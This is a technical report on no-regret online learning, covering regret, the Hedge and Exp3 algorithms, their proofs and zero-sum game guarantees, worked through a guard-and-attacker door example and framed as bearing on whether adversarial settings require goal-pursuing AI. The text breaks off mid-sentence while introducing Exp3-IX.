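# No-regret online learning as bounded adaptation against adversarial opponents

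## The repeated game and what regret measures

No-regret online learning is a theory, shared by machine learning and game theory, of how to make the same kind of decision many times without knowing in advance how the consequences will arise. An algorithm picks one action from a fixed list, observes something of how the actions turned out, adjusts, and picks again. Online learning does not assume, as most statistical methods do, that future data will come from the same source as past data. The consequences may even be chosen by someone who has read the algorithm's code and wants it to fail. The theorems guarantee that the algorithm will still do almost as well as the best single action in hindsight. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, mentions uses such as predicting clicks on web banners and routing traffic through a network.

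That guarantee bears on an argument about advanced AI, which holds that adversarial settings need systems that persistently pursue goals and look for new means when the old ones fail. According to this argument, a system confined to one task is predictable, so an adaptive opponent will find its pattern and exploit it, and the system can't respond without stepping outside its task. No-regret algorithms are a candidate counterexample because they never leave their task and have proven performance guarantees against hostile opponents. They would also fit the view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) that general-purpose AI agents offer no compelling value over collections of task-focused services. But whether the counterexample works depends on exactly what the theorems guarantee.

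### The game, round by round

The *learner* is the algorithm. The *opponent* is whoever or whatever sets the losses, which could be a burglar or a stock market (many papers say "adversary"). Before play starts, the designers fix a list of $K$ actions and a number of rounds $T$. Each round $t$ then goes like this:

1. The learner computes a probability for every action from what it has observed so far.
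2. The opponent assigns every action $a$ a loss $\ell_t(a)$ between 0 and 1.
3. The learner draws one action, $a_t$, at random according to its probabilities, and suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$.
4. The learner receives feedback about the losses.
5. The learner updates its probabilities.

Accounts differ on the order of the second and third steps. The opponent moves first in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), while both sides move at once in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). The order doesn't matter, because in both versions the opponent commits to the losses without seeing the learner's current draw.

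The rest of this report uses one example. A building has ten doors and one guard. Each night the guard chooses one door to watch and an attacker tries one door. The guard's loss is 0 if the attacker tries the watched door and 1 otherwise. So if the attacker tries door 4, the guard's loss is 0 for watching door 4 and 1 for watching any of the other nine.

The attacker may know the guard's full algorithm and every door the guard watched on earlier nights. If he also knows what feedback the guard has received, he can calculate tonight's probabilities exactly. Only the result of tonight's draw must be hidden from him.

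The learner can receive two kinds of feedback. With *full information*, it sees the loss of every action, so the guard learns each morning which door the attacker tried. With *bandit feedback*, named after the "one-armed bandit" (a slot machine), it sees only the loss of the action it took. A guard who watched door 7 and met nobody then learns only that the attacker tried one of the other nine doors. The foreword to Orabona's book gives a nearly identical example, in which a classifier chooses among ten labels and then learns either the correct label or only whether its guess was right.

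Opponents also come in two kinds. An *oblivious* opponent fixes all the losses in advance, while an *adaptive* opponent may respond to what the learner has done. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ of all the learner's actions so far. The opponent is oblivious if this loss depends only on the current action, $a_t$. An adaptive opponent need not be malicious. In an example from *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a pricing algorithm offers a discount that leads people to try a product, grow to like it and recommend it, so that later customers will pay full price.

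Games also differ in what the opponent wants. In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The door game is zero-sum if the attacker gains exactly what the guard loses. In a *general-sum* game, the two sides' interests partly overlap. For example, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi imagine a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every slot machine in every round. The owner wants the gambler's money but won't set every payout to zero, because then nobody would come. The regret guarantees hold in both kinds of game because they don't depend on the opponent's motives. They are less useful in general-sum games, where an opponent can sometimes profit from the learner's updating rule, which is one reason to study stronger measures such as swap regret.

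### What makes the adaptation bounded

In this protocol, designers fix the actions, the loss, the feedback and the duration, and the learner cannot change them. *Bounded adaptation* means learning within those limits. The guard cannot brick up a door, go looking for the attacker by day, or redefine a break-in as a success. Some algorithms require $T$ in advance and "anytime" algorithms do not, but neither kind controls when the game ends.

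Within these limits, the guard does adapt. The probabilities can shift from door to door as often as the losses warrant, and nobody has to foresee where they will go. Keeping losses low is a goal in a weak sense, but open-ended goal pursuit means steering towards an outcome across tasks and over time, using whatever new means turn up. The two differ in how they respond to failure, since mounting losses change only the guard's ten probabilities.

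### Regret

Total loss is a poor measure of such a learner, since a sufficiently hostile opponent can set every loss to 1 and no algorithm will look good. The theory therefore compares the learner with something that faced the same losses. The *regret* (in full, external regret) after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \bigl[\ell_1(a_1) + \dots + \ell_T(a_T)\bigr] - \min_a \bigl[\ell_1(a) + \dots + \ell_T(a)\bigr].$$

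The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss the best single action would have had if the learner had played it in every round against the same opponent moves. The strategy or set of strategies on the right-hand side is called the *comparator*.

In the door game, a guard who always watches the same door loses whenever the attack comes at another door, so the best fixed door is the one attacked most often. Regret then reduces to the number of attacks on that door minus the number of attacks the guard met across all doors. If the attacker tried door 4 on 300 of 1,000 nights, more than any other door, and the guard met him 260 times, the regret is 40.

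A learner is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that $R_T/T$ tends to zero or below. Because the learner draws at random, $R_T$ is random, and theorems bound it either in expectation or with high probability. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can still grow. If it equals $\sqrt{T}$, for example, it is about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, even though the average per round tends to zero.

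Regret compares the guard with the best fixed door in hindsight because the best *sequence* of doors would have met the attacker every night. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* calls the task hopeless unless one restricts the decision sequences in the comparison, and the door game shows why. Suppose the attacker picks a door uniformly at random each night. Then every guard meets him on about 100 nights in 1,000 and loses the other 900 or so, while the best sequence loses none. Every guard therefore has regret of about 900 against the best sequence, so this measure cannot be used to distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one. Against the best fixed door, the expected regret is only about 15, because one door will typically have drawn some 115 attacks by luck.

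The same example shows that low regret does not imply success, since the guard who loses 900 nights out of 1,000 has almost no regret. Only luck could have improved his result, because 0.9 per night is the *value* of this zero-sum game, the average loss when both sides play their best randomized strategies. The guard can hold his average loss to 0.9 by picking doors uniformly at random, whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can guarantee inflicting that much by the same method. If nine break-ins in ten are unacceptable, the building needs more guards or fewer doors, which a no-regret algorithm cannot provide.

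Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive opponent because it is calculated with the opponent's actual moves held fixed. Had the guard stood at door 4 every night, the attacker would presumably have stopped coming to door 4, but the comparator's losses are still based on how the attacker responded to the guard's actual moves. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could exploit this gap. Suppose that one action always provokes the opponent into setting every loss to 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action forever loses nearly every round, but so does every fixed action in the comparison, so the regret stays below a constant. Arora and colleagues propose using policy regret instead, which counts how the opponent would have reacted to the comparator. Ordinary regret keeps its plain meaning against oblivious opponents, and it remains useful in games where the learner's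 choices barely affect how well the best action does.

### Origins

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 scored a single decision by how far it fell short of the best decision for the actual state of the world. Savage disliked the name "regret", which he found too "charged with emotion". James Hannan extended the idea to a long series of games, and his 1957 paper gave a randomized algorithm whose expected average regret vanishes. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan*, his work on repeated games was fully appreciated only late in his career. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) studied repeated games in which each round produces a list of numbers, and asked when a player can steer the average list into a chosen target set. If the list holds the regret against each of the ten doors, and the target is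 "no positive entries", a player who reaches the target is a no-regret learner. Blackwell noted that his theorem yields essentially Hannan's guarantee. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, later showed that no-regret algorithms can also be turned into algorithms for Blackwell's problem.

### Why a deterministic learner fails

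Hannan's algorithm has to draw its actions at random. If the learner were deterministic, its past observations would determine its next action, and an opponent who knew the algorithm could compute that action before the round began. The opponent could then assign a loss of 1 to that action and 0 to all the others, so the learner would lose 1 in every round, for a total of $T$ over $T$ rounds.

The opponent assigns exactly one unit of loss per round, so the losses of all $K$ actions add up to $T$, and the comparator, the best fixed action, loses at most $T/K$. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 1,000 and the comparator loses at most 500. The regret is therefore at least 500, and this lower bound doubles when the number of rounds doubles, so the learner is not no-regret. The argument applies to every deterministic rule on a finite list of actions.

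Even an oblivious opponent can inflict ruinous losses on a deterministic player. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that oblivious and adaptive opponents are equivalent against such a player, because the opponent can simulate the whole game and choose all the losses before the first round.

The attacker in the door game cannot use exactly this recipe, because attacking one door makes all nine others bad choices, not only the one the guard picked. He can instead use a variant that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give for the general game, attacking door 1 on nights when the guard will be elsewhere and door 2 on nights when the guard will be at door 1. The guard never meets him and loses all 1,000 nights. Since all the attacks fall on two doors, one of those doors receives at least 500, and a guard who had stayed there every night would have lost at most 500 nights. A guard who chose a door each night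 by rolling a ten-sided die, and learned nothing, would have lost about 900, still fewer than the deterministic learner.

Deterministic rules fail in this way when the learner must choose from a finite list of actions, but they can work in other games. Orabona opens his book with a game in which the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to the opponent's number. If the learner always guesses the average of the opponent's past numbers, its regret is at most $4 + 4\ln T$, about 32 after 1,000 rounds, even if the opponent sees each guess before choosing. The learner can hedge by guessing a number in the middle. A guard cannot stand between two doors, so the closest substitute is to choose a door at random.

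This weakens one step of the argument for goal-pursuing AI. An AI confined to a task is not necessarily predictable enough to exploit, since an attacker who has the guard's complete source code still cannot predict where the guard will be tonight. The unpredictability comes from random choices and requires no goals, but the randomness must stay private. An attacker who obtains the seed of the guard's random-number generator faces a deterministic learner again and wins every night.

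Randomizing is also not enough. If the attacker tries door 4 every night, the guard with the ten-sided die loses about 900 nights, while a guard posted at door 4 would have lost none. The probabilities have to respond to past losses, but not so closely that the guard becomes predictable again.

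## Multiplicative weights when every action's loss is visible

A simple way to learn from past attacks is to watch whichever door has been attacked most so far, picking at random among ties. Blum and Mansour call this rule Randomized Greedy in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. An attacker can beat it by alternating between doors 1 and 2. After each odd night, door 1 leads by one attack, so the guard goes there while the attacker goes to door 2. After each even night, the two doors are tied, and the guard meets the attacker half the time. The guard loses on about three nights in four, whereas a guard who stayed at either door would have lost on half of them. His regret is therefore about $T/4$, so Randomized Greedy is not a no-regret rule.

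Blum and Mansour observe that Randomized Greedy loses most when few actions are tied for the lead. Their remedy is to keep some probability on actions that are close to the best and to reduce that probability gradually as those actions fall behind. Multiplicative weights algorithms do this. The best known is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire (1995) introduced under that name in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*.

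### The algorithm, and three nights by hand

Hedge needs full information, so the guard must learn each morning which door the attacker tried. It has one adjustable number, the *learning rate* $\eta > 0$, and runs as follows:

1. Before the first round, give every action $a$ the weight $w_1(a) = 1$.
2. In round $t$, add up the weights to get the total $W_t$, and give each action the probability $p_t(a) = w_t(a)/W_t$.
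3. Draw one action according to these probabilities and play it.
4. Observe the loss $\ell_t(a)$ of every action, including those not played.
5. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$ to get $w_{t+1}(a)$, and go back to step 2.

In each round, Hedge leaves an action's weight unchanged if the action loses 0 and multiplies it by $e^{-\eta}$ if the action loses 1. The update doesn't depend on which action the learner drew. After $t$ rounds, an action with total loss $L_t(a)$ has weight $e^{-\eta L_t(a)}$, so Hedge needs to store only one number per action.

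Suppose there are three doors and $\eta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so that a loss of 1 halves a weight. This $\eta$ is far too high for a long game, but it makes the arithmetic easy. The attacker tries door 2 twice and then door 3.

| Night | Probabilities of doors 1, 2, 3 | Attacked door | Expected loss | New weights | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 2 |
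| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4, 1, 1/4 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 3 | 5/6 | 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 | 7/8 |

On the fourth night the guard would watch the three doors with probabilities 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. His expected losses over the first three nights add up to 2. Watching door 2 every night was the best fixed choice and would have led to one loss, so his expected regret is 1.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the guard responds to the record. With $\eta$ close to 0, he behaves like the guard with the die, who learns nothing. With a very large $\eta$, nearly all the weight is on the current leaders, and Hedge behaves like Randomized Greedy.

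### Proof of the regret bound

The proof tracks the total weight. In the table, the total falls by a third on night 1, a quarter on night 2 and five-twelfths on night 3. Each of these fractions is half the learner's expected loss that night, so the total shrinks quickly if the learner keeps losing. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best action, which falls only when that action loses. So the learner can't lose much more than the best action does.

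Let $\bar\ell_t = \sum_a p_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)$ be the learner's expected loss in round $t$, $\bar L$ the sum of these losses over all $T$ rounds, and $L^*$ the total loss of the best fixed action.

**The total weight stays above a floor.** All weights are positive, so their sum is at least as large as any one of them, including the best action's:

$$W_{T+1} \;\ge\; e^{-\eta L^*}.$$

**Expected loss shrinks the total.** From one round to the next, the total changes by the factor

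$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}.$$

This is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of an action drawn from $p_t$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1, gives

$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \;\le\; -\eta\,\bar\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

The lemma follows from a bound on the second derivative of the left side as a function of $\eta$. At $\eta = 0$, the left side equals 0 and has slope $-\bar\ell_t$. Its second derivative is always the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the left side therefore exceeds $-\eta\bar\ell_t$ by at most $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\cdot\eta^2 = \eta^2/8$.

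**Combine the two.** Adding the last inequality over all rounds, and using $W_1 = K$, gives $\ln W_{T+1} \le \ln K - \eta \bar L + \eta^2 T/8$. The floor gives $\ln W_{T+1} \ge -\eta L^*$. Putting these together and dividing by $\eta$,

$$\bar L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

**Choose the learning rate.** The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$. Then

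$$\bar L - L^* \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, T \ln K}.$$

This bound grows like $\sqrt T$, so average regret tends to zero and Hedge is no-regret. The constant depends on how tightly we bound the change in total weight. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma and obtains $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, which is twice as large, leaving the sharper version as an exercise.

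### Why the opponent's method doesn't matter

Each inequality in the proof holds for any losses between 0 and 1, however they are generated, and the only probabilities are the learner's own. The losses can follow a trend, repeat, or depend on one another and on everything the learner has done. Freund and Schapire note that the opponent may even choose the losses after seeing the learner's current probabilities.

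The proof requires that the losses lie in a known range, that the learner see all of them, and that the opponent not see the current draw. Against an adaptive opponent, the usual caveat about regret applies, because $L^*$ takes the opponent's actual moves as given.

The bound applies to the guard's expected losses, but his actual losses also depend on his random draws. Over 10,000 nights, a standard concentration inequality shows that, with 95% probability, his actual total exceeds the expected total by no more than about 122 losses. This holds even against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker commits to a door each night before the guard draws.

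### How good the bound is

No algorithm can do substantially better than Hedge in general. Suppose the opponent sets every action's loss in every round by tossing a fair coin. Every learner's expected loss is then $T/2$, since past tosses don't help predict the next one. The best fixed action in hindsight has a lower expected loss, because it is the one with the luckiest of $K$ sequences of tosses. Seldin cites a theorem that its expected advantage approaches $\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} T \ln K}$ as $K$ and $T$ grow. This matches the upper bound on Hedge's regret, and he calls such a match extremely rare.

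Regret must grow like $\sqrt T$ even with two actions. Blum and Mansour show this by letting a fair coin decide which action loses in each round. After $T$ tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by order $\sqrt T$, and the better action's total loss is below any learner's expected loss by half that difference.

The bound depends much more weakly on the number of actions, which enters the proof only through $W_1 = K$ and only as a logarithm. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 multiplies the bound by $\sqrt 3$, and going from 10 to a million multiplies it by $\sqrt 6$. Blum and Mansour use another construction to show that some such dependence is unavoidable. In each round, a random half of the actions that have not yet lost anything lose 0, and all the others lose 1. With 1,000 actions and nine rounds, every learner has an expected loss of at least 4.5, while at least one action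 has lost nothing.

Because lengthening the list of actions adds so little regret, designers can list whole plans instead of single moves. If the guard treats each assignment of doors to the seven days of the week as one action, he has ten million actions, but his regret bound over 10,000 nights rises only from about 107 to about 284. He then competes with the best weekly schedule, which helps against an attacker who prefers a different door each weekday. The designers still have to think of using weekly schedules beforehand. Computation can also become a problem, because plain Hedge updates every weight every night. In this case, seven copies of Hedge, one for each day of the week, give the same bound with only 70 weights.

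Freund and Schapire also allow unequal starting weights, so designers can build in prior suspicions. The bound for each action $a$ then contains $\ln(1/p_1(a))$ instead of $\ln K$, where $p_1(a)$ is the action's starting probability. A guard who starts with half his weight on door 4 will adapt faster if the attacker favours that door and somewhat more slowly if the attacker favours another.

### Setting the learning rate without knowing the duration

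The best $\eta$ depends on $T$, but using twice or half that value raises the bound by only 25%.

Designers who don't know $T$ can start by tuning Hedge for one round, then double the guess and restart with equal weights each time the game outlasts it. The bounds for the stretches between restarts form a geometric series, whose sum is at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known $T$. A smoother method shrinks the learning rate over time and recomputes the weights each round from the total losses, using the current rate. In *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), the rate in round $t$ is $2\sqrt{\ln K/t}$, and regret stays below $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ for every $T$, which is $\sqrt 2$ times the bound for a known $T$.

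Knowing something about the losses helps more than knowing $T$. Designers who know in advance that the best action will lose at most $\tilde L$ in total can use Freund and Schapire's tuning to keep regret to at most $\sqrt{2\tilde L \ln K} + \ln K$. If the guard knows that the attacker will choose the same door on all but at most 100 of 10,000 nights, the guard's regret is at most about 24, even if nobody knows which door it is.

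### The guard with ten doors

With 10 doors and 10,000 nights, the formula gives

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln 10}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.043, \qquad \text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times \ln 10}{2}} \approx 107,$$

or about 0.011 a night. Each attack raises the attacked door's weight by about 4.4% relative to the other doors. One night hardly changes the guard's probabilities, but a persistent pattern does. What the guard loses depends on the attacker:

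- **He always tries door 4.** The guard's probability of watching door 4 passes one half after 52 attacks and nine-tenths after 103. He expects about 54 losses in all, nearly all of them early, while the guard with the die would lose about 9,000.
- **He alternates between doors 1 and 2.** The guard expects to lose about 5,091 nights, against 5,000 for the better door and about 7,500 for Randomized Greedy.
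- **He tries one door on 30% of nights.** That door, watched throughout, would have lost 7,000 nights. The guard expects to lose at most about 7,107, or 0.711 a night, however the attacker spreads his other attacks and whenever the 3,000 nights fall.
- **He picks a door evenly at random.** The guard loses about 0.9 a night, as any guard would.

The first two attackers show what the two terms of the regret bound measure. The term $\ln K/\eta$, about 54 here, is the cost of starting without knowing which door matters, and the attacker who always tries door 4 inflicts almost exactly that. The alternating attacker also profits from the guard's slight lean towards the current leader. On every second night door 1 is one attack ahead, and the guard watches it with probability of about 0.511 instead of 0.5. Over the whole game this lean costs him another 54 losses or so, which is the term $\eta T/8$.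 (The alternating attacker inflicts less of the start-up cost, because he uses two doors.)

An attacker who knows the algorithm can go each night to the door the guard is least likely to watch. This spreads his attacks almost evenly, which keeps the guard's probabilities almost even too. Over 10,000 nights he can expect about 9,019 successful break-ins, only 19 more than if he chose doors at random. Complete knowledge of the algorithm therefore helps him very little in this game, even though the guard only updates ten weights.

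The guarantee is much weaker in short games. The regret bound is about 0.107 a night over 100 nights, even with $\eta$ tuned for that length, which is ten times the bound over 10,000 nights. The guard can't tell a pattern from chance much faster than this, and no lower learning rate or better rule will remove the regret entirely. For example, every guard's expected regret over 10,000 nights is about 49 against the attacker who picks doors evenly at random.

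### The guarantee in zero-sum games

The ten-door game has a value of 0.9, and Hedge keeps the guard's average loss near or below that. Over 10,000 nights, some door must receive at least a tenth of the attacks, so the best fixed door loses on at most 9,000 nights. The regret bound adds 107, so the guard's expected loss is at most about 9,107 nights, or 0.911 a night, against any attacker.

The same argument works for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions and losses between 0 and 1. Let $v$ be the value of the game and $q$ the frequencies with which the opponent has used its moves over $T$ rounds. By definition, the learner has an optimal randomized strategy that loses at most $v$ on average against any mixture of moves, including $q$. A randomized strategy's loss is an average over its actions, so at least one single action also loses at most $v$ against $q$. The best fixed action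 therefore satisfies $L^* \le vT$, and the regret bound for Hedge gives

$$\frac{\bar L}{T} \;\le\; v + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

A player who knows the game could compute an optimal randomized strategy and play it every round. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, give three reasons why this may not work well: the player may not know the table of losses, the table may be too large for the computation, and the opponent may not be truly adversarial. The guard with the die plays optimally but can't take advantage of an attacker's habits. Hedge can adapt to those habits, and its average loss per night is at most 0.011 above the level he guarantees.

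Hedge also needs no model of the opponent. Freund and Schapire point out that the guarantee holds even if the learner knows nothing about the game while the opponent knows both the game and the algorithm. The learner only needs to see what each action would have lost after each round. If it sees only the loss of the action it took, it needs an algorithm such as Exp3, which estimates the missing losses.

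This is direct evidence against the claim that playing well against an adaptive adversary requires open-ended goal pursuit. In a zero-sum game with a fixed list of actions, a simple update rule guarantees nearly as much as the best possible player could. The result is less informative about general-sum games, where the learner's average loss still can't rise much above the level it could guarantee by itself, but that level may be far worse than what it could have achieved.

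### When both sides learn

If both players in a zero-sum game use no-regret algorithms, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Let $M(p, q)$ be the guard's expected loss when he plays the probabilities $p$ and the attacker plays $q$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be each side's probabilities averaged over all rounds. Suppose each side learns from its expected losses against the other's current probabilities, and its average regret on those losses is at most $\varepsilon$.

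Low regret for the guard means that his average loss is at most $\min_i M(i, \bar q) + \varepsilon$, where $i$ runs over his doors. Low regret for the attacker, whose gain is the guard's loss, means that the same average is at least $\max_j M(\bar p, j) - \varepsilon$. Combining the two,

$$v \;\le\; \max_j M(\bar p, j) \;\le\; \min_i M(i, \bar q) + 2\varepsilon \;\le\; v + 2\varepsilon.$$

The outer inequalities hold because the guard cannot guarantee a loss below $v$ and the attacker cannot guarantee inflicting more than $v$. So a guard who plays $\bar p$ loses at most $v + 2\varepsilon$ against any attacker, and an attacker who plays $\bar q$ inflicts at least $v - 2\varepsilon$ on any guard. If both sides run Hedge for 10,000 nights with ten doors, $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.021. The guard's average probability is then at least 7.8% for every door, and the attacker's is at most 12.2%.

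This argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the lowest loss the guard can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can guarantee to inflict. Blum and Mansour suppose that the two levels differ by some fixed gap. With two no-regret learners, the gap would be at most $2\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, so no fixed gap can exist. Freund and Schapire prove the theorem with only one learner, whose opponent makes the most damaging reply in every round.

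The averages have to approach equilibrium, but the probabilities on a particular night may not. With two doors, a guard who leans towards door 1 drives the attacker towards door 2, the guard follows, and the attacker moves back to door 1. With a fixed learning rate, these swings can grow even while their average settles near one half. Anyone using two learners to compute a good strategy, as the designers of poker programs do, should therefore take the average strategy rather than the last one.

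### From weighted voting to a general method

Hedge grew out of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which predicts yes-or-no events by polling $K$ experts. Each expert's vote counts in proportion to its weight, and an expert who is wrong loses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that weight. Whenever the weighted majority is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$ of its previous value. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) survey this algorithm and its many relatives in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*. In an earlier draft, they show that the algorithm makes at most $2(1+\varepsilon)m + (2\ln K)/\varepsilon$ mistakes, where $m$ is the number made by the best expert.

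The 2 in front of $m$ arises because the voter is deterministic. If an expert is wrong on 1,000 days, the voter could be wrong on 2,000, so the voter is not no-regret. Littlestone and Warmuth's randomized version follows one expert drawn with probability proportional to its weight. Blum and Mansour show that its expected number of mistakes is at most $(1+\eta)m + (\ln K)/\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the fraction of weight that a wrong expert loses. A small enough $\eta$ brings the multiplier on $m$ as close to 1 as desired.

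Freund and Schapire extended the method in 1995 from predictions to any decision with bounded losses. Their example was a gambler who divides his stake among friends according to how well they have been betting. They also derived AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many barely adequate classifiers into an accurate one. They developed the method's application to repeated games in their 1996 paper and then in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), where they proved that a variant of the algorithm is optimal in a strong sense.

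Researchers in other fields had meanwhile found similar rules independently. Arora, Hazan and Kale trace the idea to "fictitious play" in early 1950s game theory, where each player makes the best reply to the opponent's past moves. They also find it in computational geometry and in fast methods for linear programming. They argue that all algorithms students should learn the idea alongside basic tools such as divide-and-conquer and dynamic programming.

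## Bandit algorithms when only the chosen action's loss is visible

Hedge needs every action's loss, but under bandit feedback the guard sees only the result at his own door. He should mostly watch the doors that have drawn attacks, but he must also keep visiting the others, because otherwise he can't tell when the attacker has moved.

### Exp3

The standard algorithm for this problem is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", which Peter Auer and colleagues introduced. It is Hedge run on estimated losses. Each round goes as follows:

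1. Draw an action $a_t$ from the current probabilities $p_t$ and observe its loss.
2. Estimate that action's loss as $\hat\ell_t(a_t) = \ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$, and every other action's loss as 0.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(a)}$ and recompute the probabilities, as in Hedge.

The division in step 2 is *importance weighting*. An action that the learner takes one time in ten gets a tenth of the observations it would get under full information, so each observation counts ten times. For an action with probability $p_t(a)$, the estimate averages out to

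$$p_t(a)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(a)}{p_t(a)} + \bigl(1-p_t(a)\bigr)\cdot 0 = \ell_t(a),$$

which is the true loss. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every action, including the nine that the learner didn't take.

On the first night the guard watches each door with probability 0.1. Suppose he watches door 7 and the attacker goes elsewhere. The loss estimate for door 7 is 10, and with the learning rate for 10,000 nights (about 0.0068), the probability of watching it falls from 0.1 to about 0.094. If he had met the attacker, his loss and all ten estimates would have been 0, and no probability would have changed, because this form of Exp3 updates the probabilities only after a nonzero loss.

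The estimates are right on average but individually wild. Their variance is $\ell_t(a)^2\,(1/p_t(a) - 1)$, so for a loss of 1 it is 9 at a probability of 0.1 and 99 at a probability of 0.01. This is what costs performance. The proof of Hedge's bound carries over except for Hoeffding's lemma, which needs losses of at most 1. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ instead, and the price per round becomes $\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2$. Only the chosen action contributes to that sum, so it equals $\ell_t(a_t)^2/p_t(a_t)$. Averaged over the draw, this is $\sum_a \ell_t(a)^2$, which is at most $K$. Hence

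$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2} \;=\; \sqrt{2TK\ln K} \quad\text{at}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{KT}}.$$

(Strictly, this bounds a slightly weaker quantity, which coincides with expected regret only when the opponent is oblivious.)

For ten doors and 10,000 nights, Exp3's bound is about 679, or 0.068 a night, compared with 107 for Hedge. Exp3 needs $4K$ times as many rounds to match Hedge's bound per round, which for this guard means 400,000 nights, or more than a thousand years.

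Better algorithms can remove only the logarithm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that for every learner, some random source of losses forces a regret of at least $\sqrt{TK}/20$. Over $T$ rounds, the learner plays at least one action no more than $T/K$ times, so it can't reliably tell a fair coin from one biased by about $\sqrt{K/T}$. Missing an advantage of that size in every round adds up to a regret of about $\sqrt{TK}$. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck later removed the logarithm with algorithms whose regret against an oblivious opponent is of order $\sqrt{TK}$.

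The lower bound is for games in general, and the door game is easier than most because the attacker attacks only one door each night. Designers can use a version of Exp3 that counts gains, crediting a door when the guard meets the attacker there. Against an oblivious opponent, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KG^*}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $G^*$ is the number of attacks on the most attacked door. If the attacks are spread evenly, $G^*$ is about 1,000 and the square root is 100 instead of 316. Extra observations also help. If the ten doors stand in a row and the guard can also see the doors on either side of him, results that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe replace $K$ with five, the largest number of doors of which no two are neighbours.

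### Why a good average can hide bad runs

The building's owner runs the algorithm only once, so the spread of possible regret matters as well as the average. An expected regret of 100 could mean about 100 in every run, or 50 in 99 runs out of 100 and 5,000 in the other.

Exp3 can have such bad runs. Suppose the attacker has avoided door 4 for years, and the guard's probability of watching it has drifted down to one in a thousand. One night the guard happens to watch door 4 and meets nobody. The estimated loss is 1,000, and the update cuts the door's probability to roughly one in a million. If the attacker then switches to door 4, the other doors must accumulate about 1,000 nights' worth of additional losses to undo that one visit. The estimates are still unbiased on average across runs, because in most runs the guard never makes the visit and door 4's estimated loss is too low, but this doesn't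 help the guard in a run where he did.

Adaptive opponents add a second problem. Exp3's bound controls the *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner with the action that is best on average over all possible runs. Regret proper uses the action that was best in the run that took place. Suppose an attacker notes which door the guard watched on the first night and attacks the next door along every night after that. In each run, a guard who always watched the attacked door would have stopped him almost every night. But each door is equally likely to be the one attacked, so always watching any given door loses about 9,000 nights on average across runs. A guard who picks a door at random each night also loses about 9,000, so his pseudo-regret is about zero and his regret is about 9,000. Exp3 would probably cope with this attacker, but a bound on pseudo-regret can't show it.

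Guarantees that hold with high probability deal with both problems, because they concern the regret of the actual run. Auer and colleagues obtained one with Exp3.P, a modified version of Exp3. It adds a small bonus to every action's estimated gain, larger for actions with low probability, so that the totals are very unlikely to understate how good an action is. It also mixes some uniform random play into the learner's probabilities to force exploration. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$. In the door game, the forced exploration takes up about 5% of nights, however clear the attacker's habits have become.

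Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that forced exploration is unnecessary. His algorithm, Exp3-IX, changes only the divisor:

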